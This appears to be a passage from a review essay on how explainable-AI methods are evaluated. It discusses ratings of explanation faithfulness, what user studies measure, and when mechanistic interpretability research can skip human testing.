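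That study also found that people who care about users want faithful explanations. The researchers asked 35 experts on explainable AI, from both the AI and HCI communities, to rate the importance of 12 qualities of an explanation on a scale from 1 to 5. They asked the same questions of 32 crowd workers, chosen for their investment experience, who had to imagine an AI that advises investors. Faithfulness had the highest overall average rating, 4.31, but its rating varied with the purpose of the explanation. It scored 4.66 for auditing a model, well ahead of every other quality, and 4.10 for learning what an AI system can do, slightly below being easy to understand, at 4.24. One expert said that leaving out some details might help people who were new to a system.

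These ratings are opinions about imagined situations, and few people would say they don't mind an untruthful explanation. The published ratings also combine the AI and HCI experts, so they can't show whether the two groups agreed. But they count against the idea that only machine-learning researchers care whether an explanation is true.

User studies do not always measure utility. Among the 97 papers that Rong and colleagues reviewed, 31 measured trust, 25 tested understanding objectively, and 20 measured how well people and AI performed together. Suh and colleagues report that many of the human evaluations they read only asked whether participants found a method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not say how many people took part. Machine-learning researchers have also been inconsistent. In the papers that Nauta and colleagues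 reviewed, coherence was one of the two properties researchers measured most often, ahead of faithfulness in the narrow sense. Coherence is agreement with what people already believe, which is a form of plausibility.

Some of the strongest advocates of human testing also accept that not all research needs it. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanations are valuable only if the people who use them can understand and act on them, but they exempt research on model internals whose main aim is scientific understanding. They also consider faithfulness necessary in most cases, with an exception for users who only want to know whether to rely on a particular answer. Suh and colleagues also exempt work on mechanisms and scientific discovery from human testing, because experts can directly check the principles it reports.

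Suh and colleagues expect work that needs no user study to be a small minority. That may be true of the whole Scopus database, but it is less likely at machine-learning conferences, where nearly a fifth of the papers in the survey were mainly about mechanistic interpretability. How many of these papers are exempt depends on what they claim. A paper that only describes how GPT-2 chooses between two names needs no user study. If the paper also claims that the description will help developers find faults, it is no longer exempt, because that is a claim about developers.
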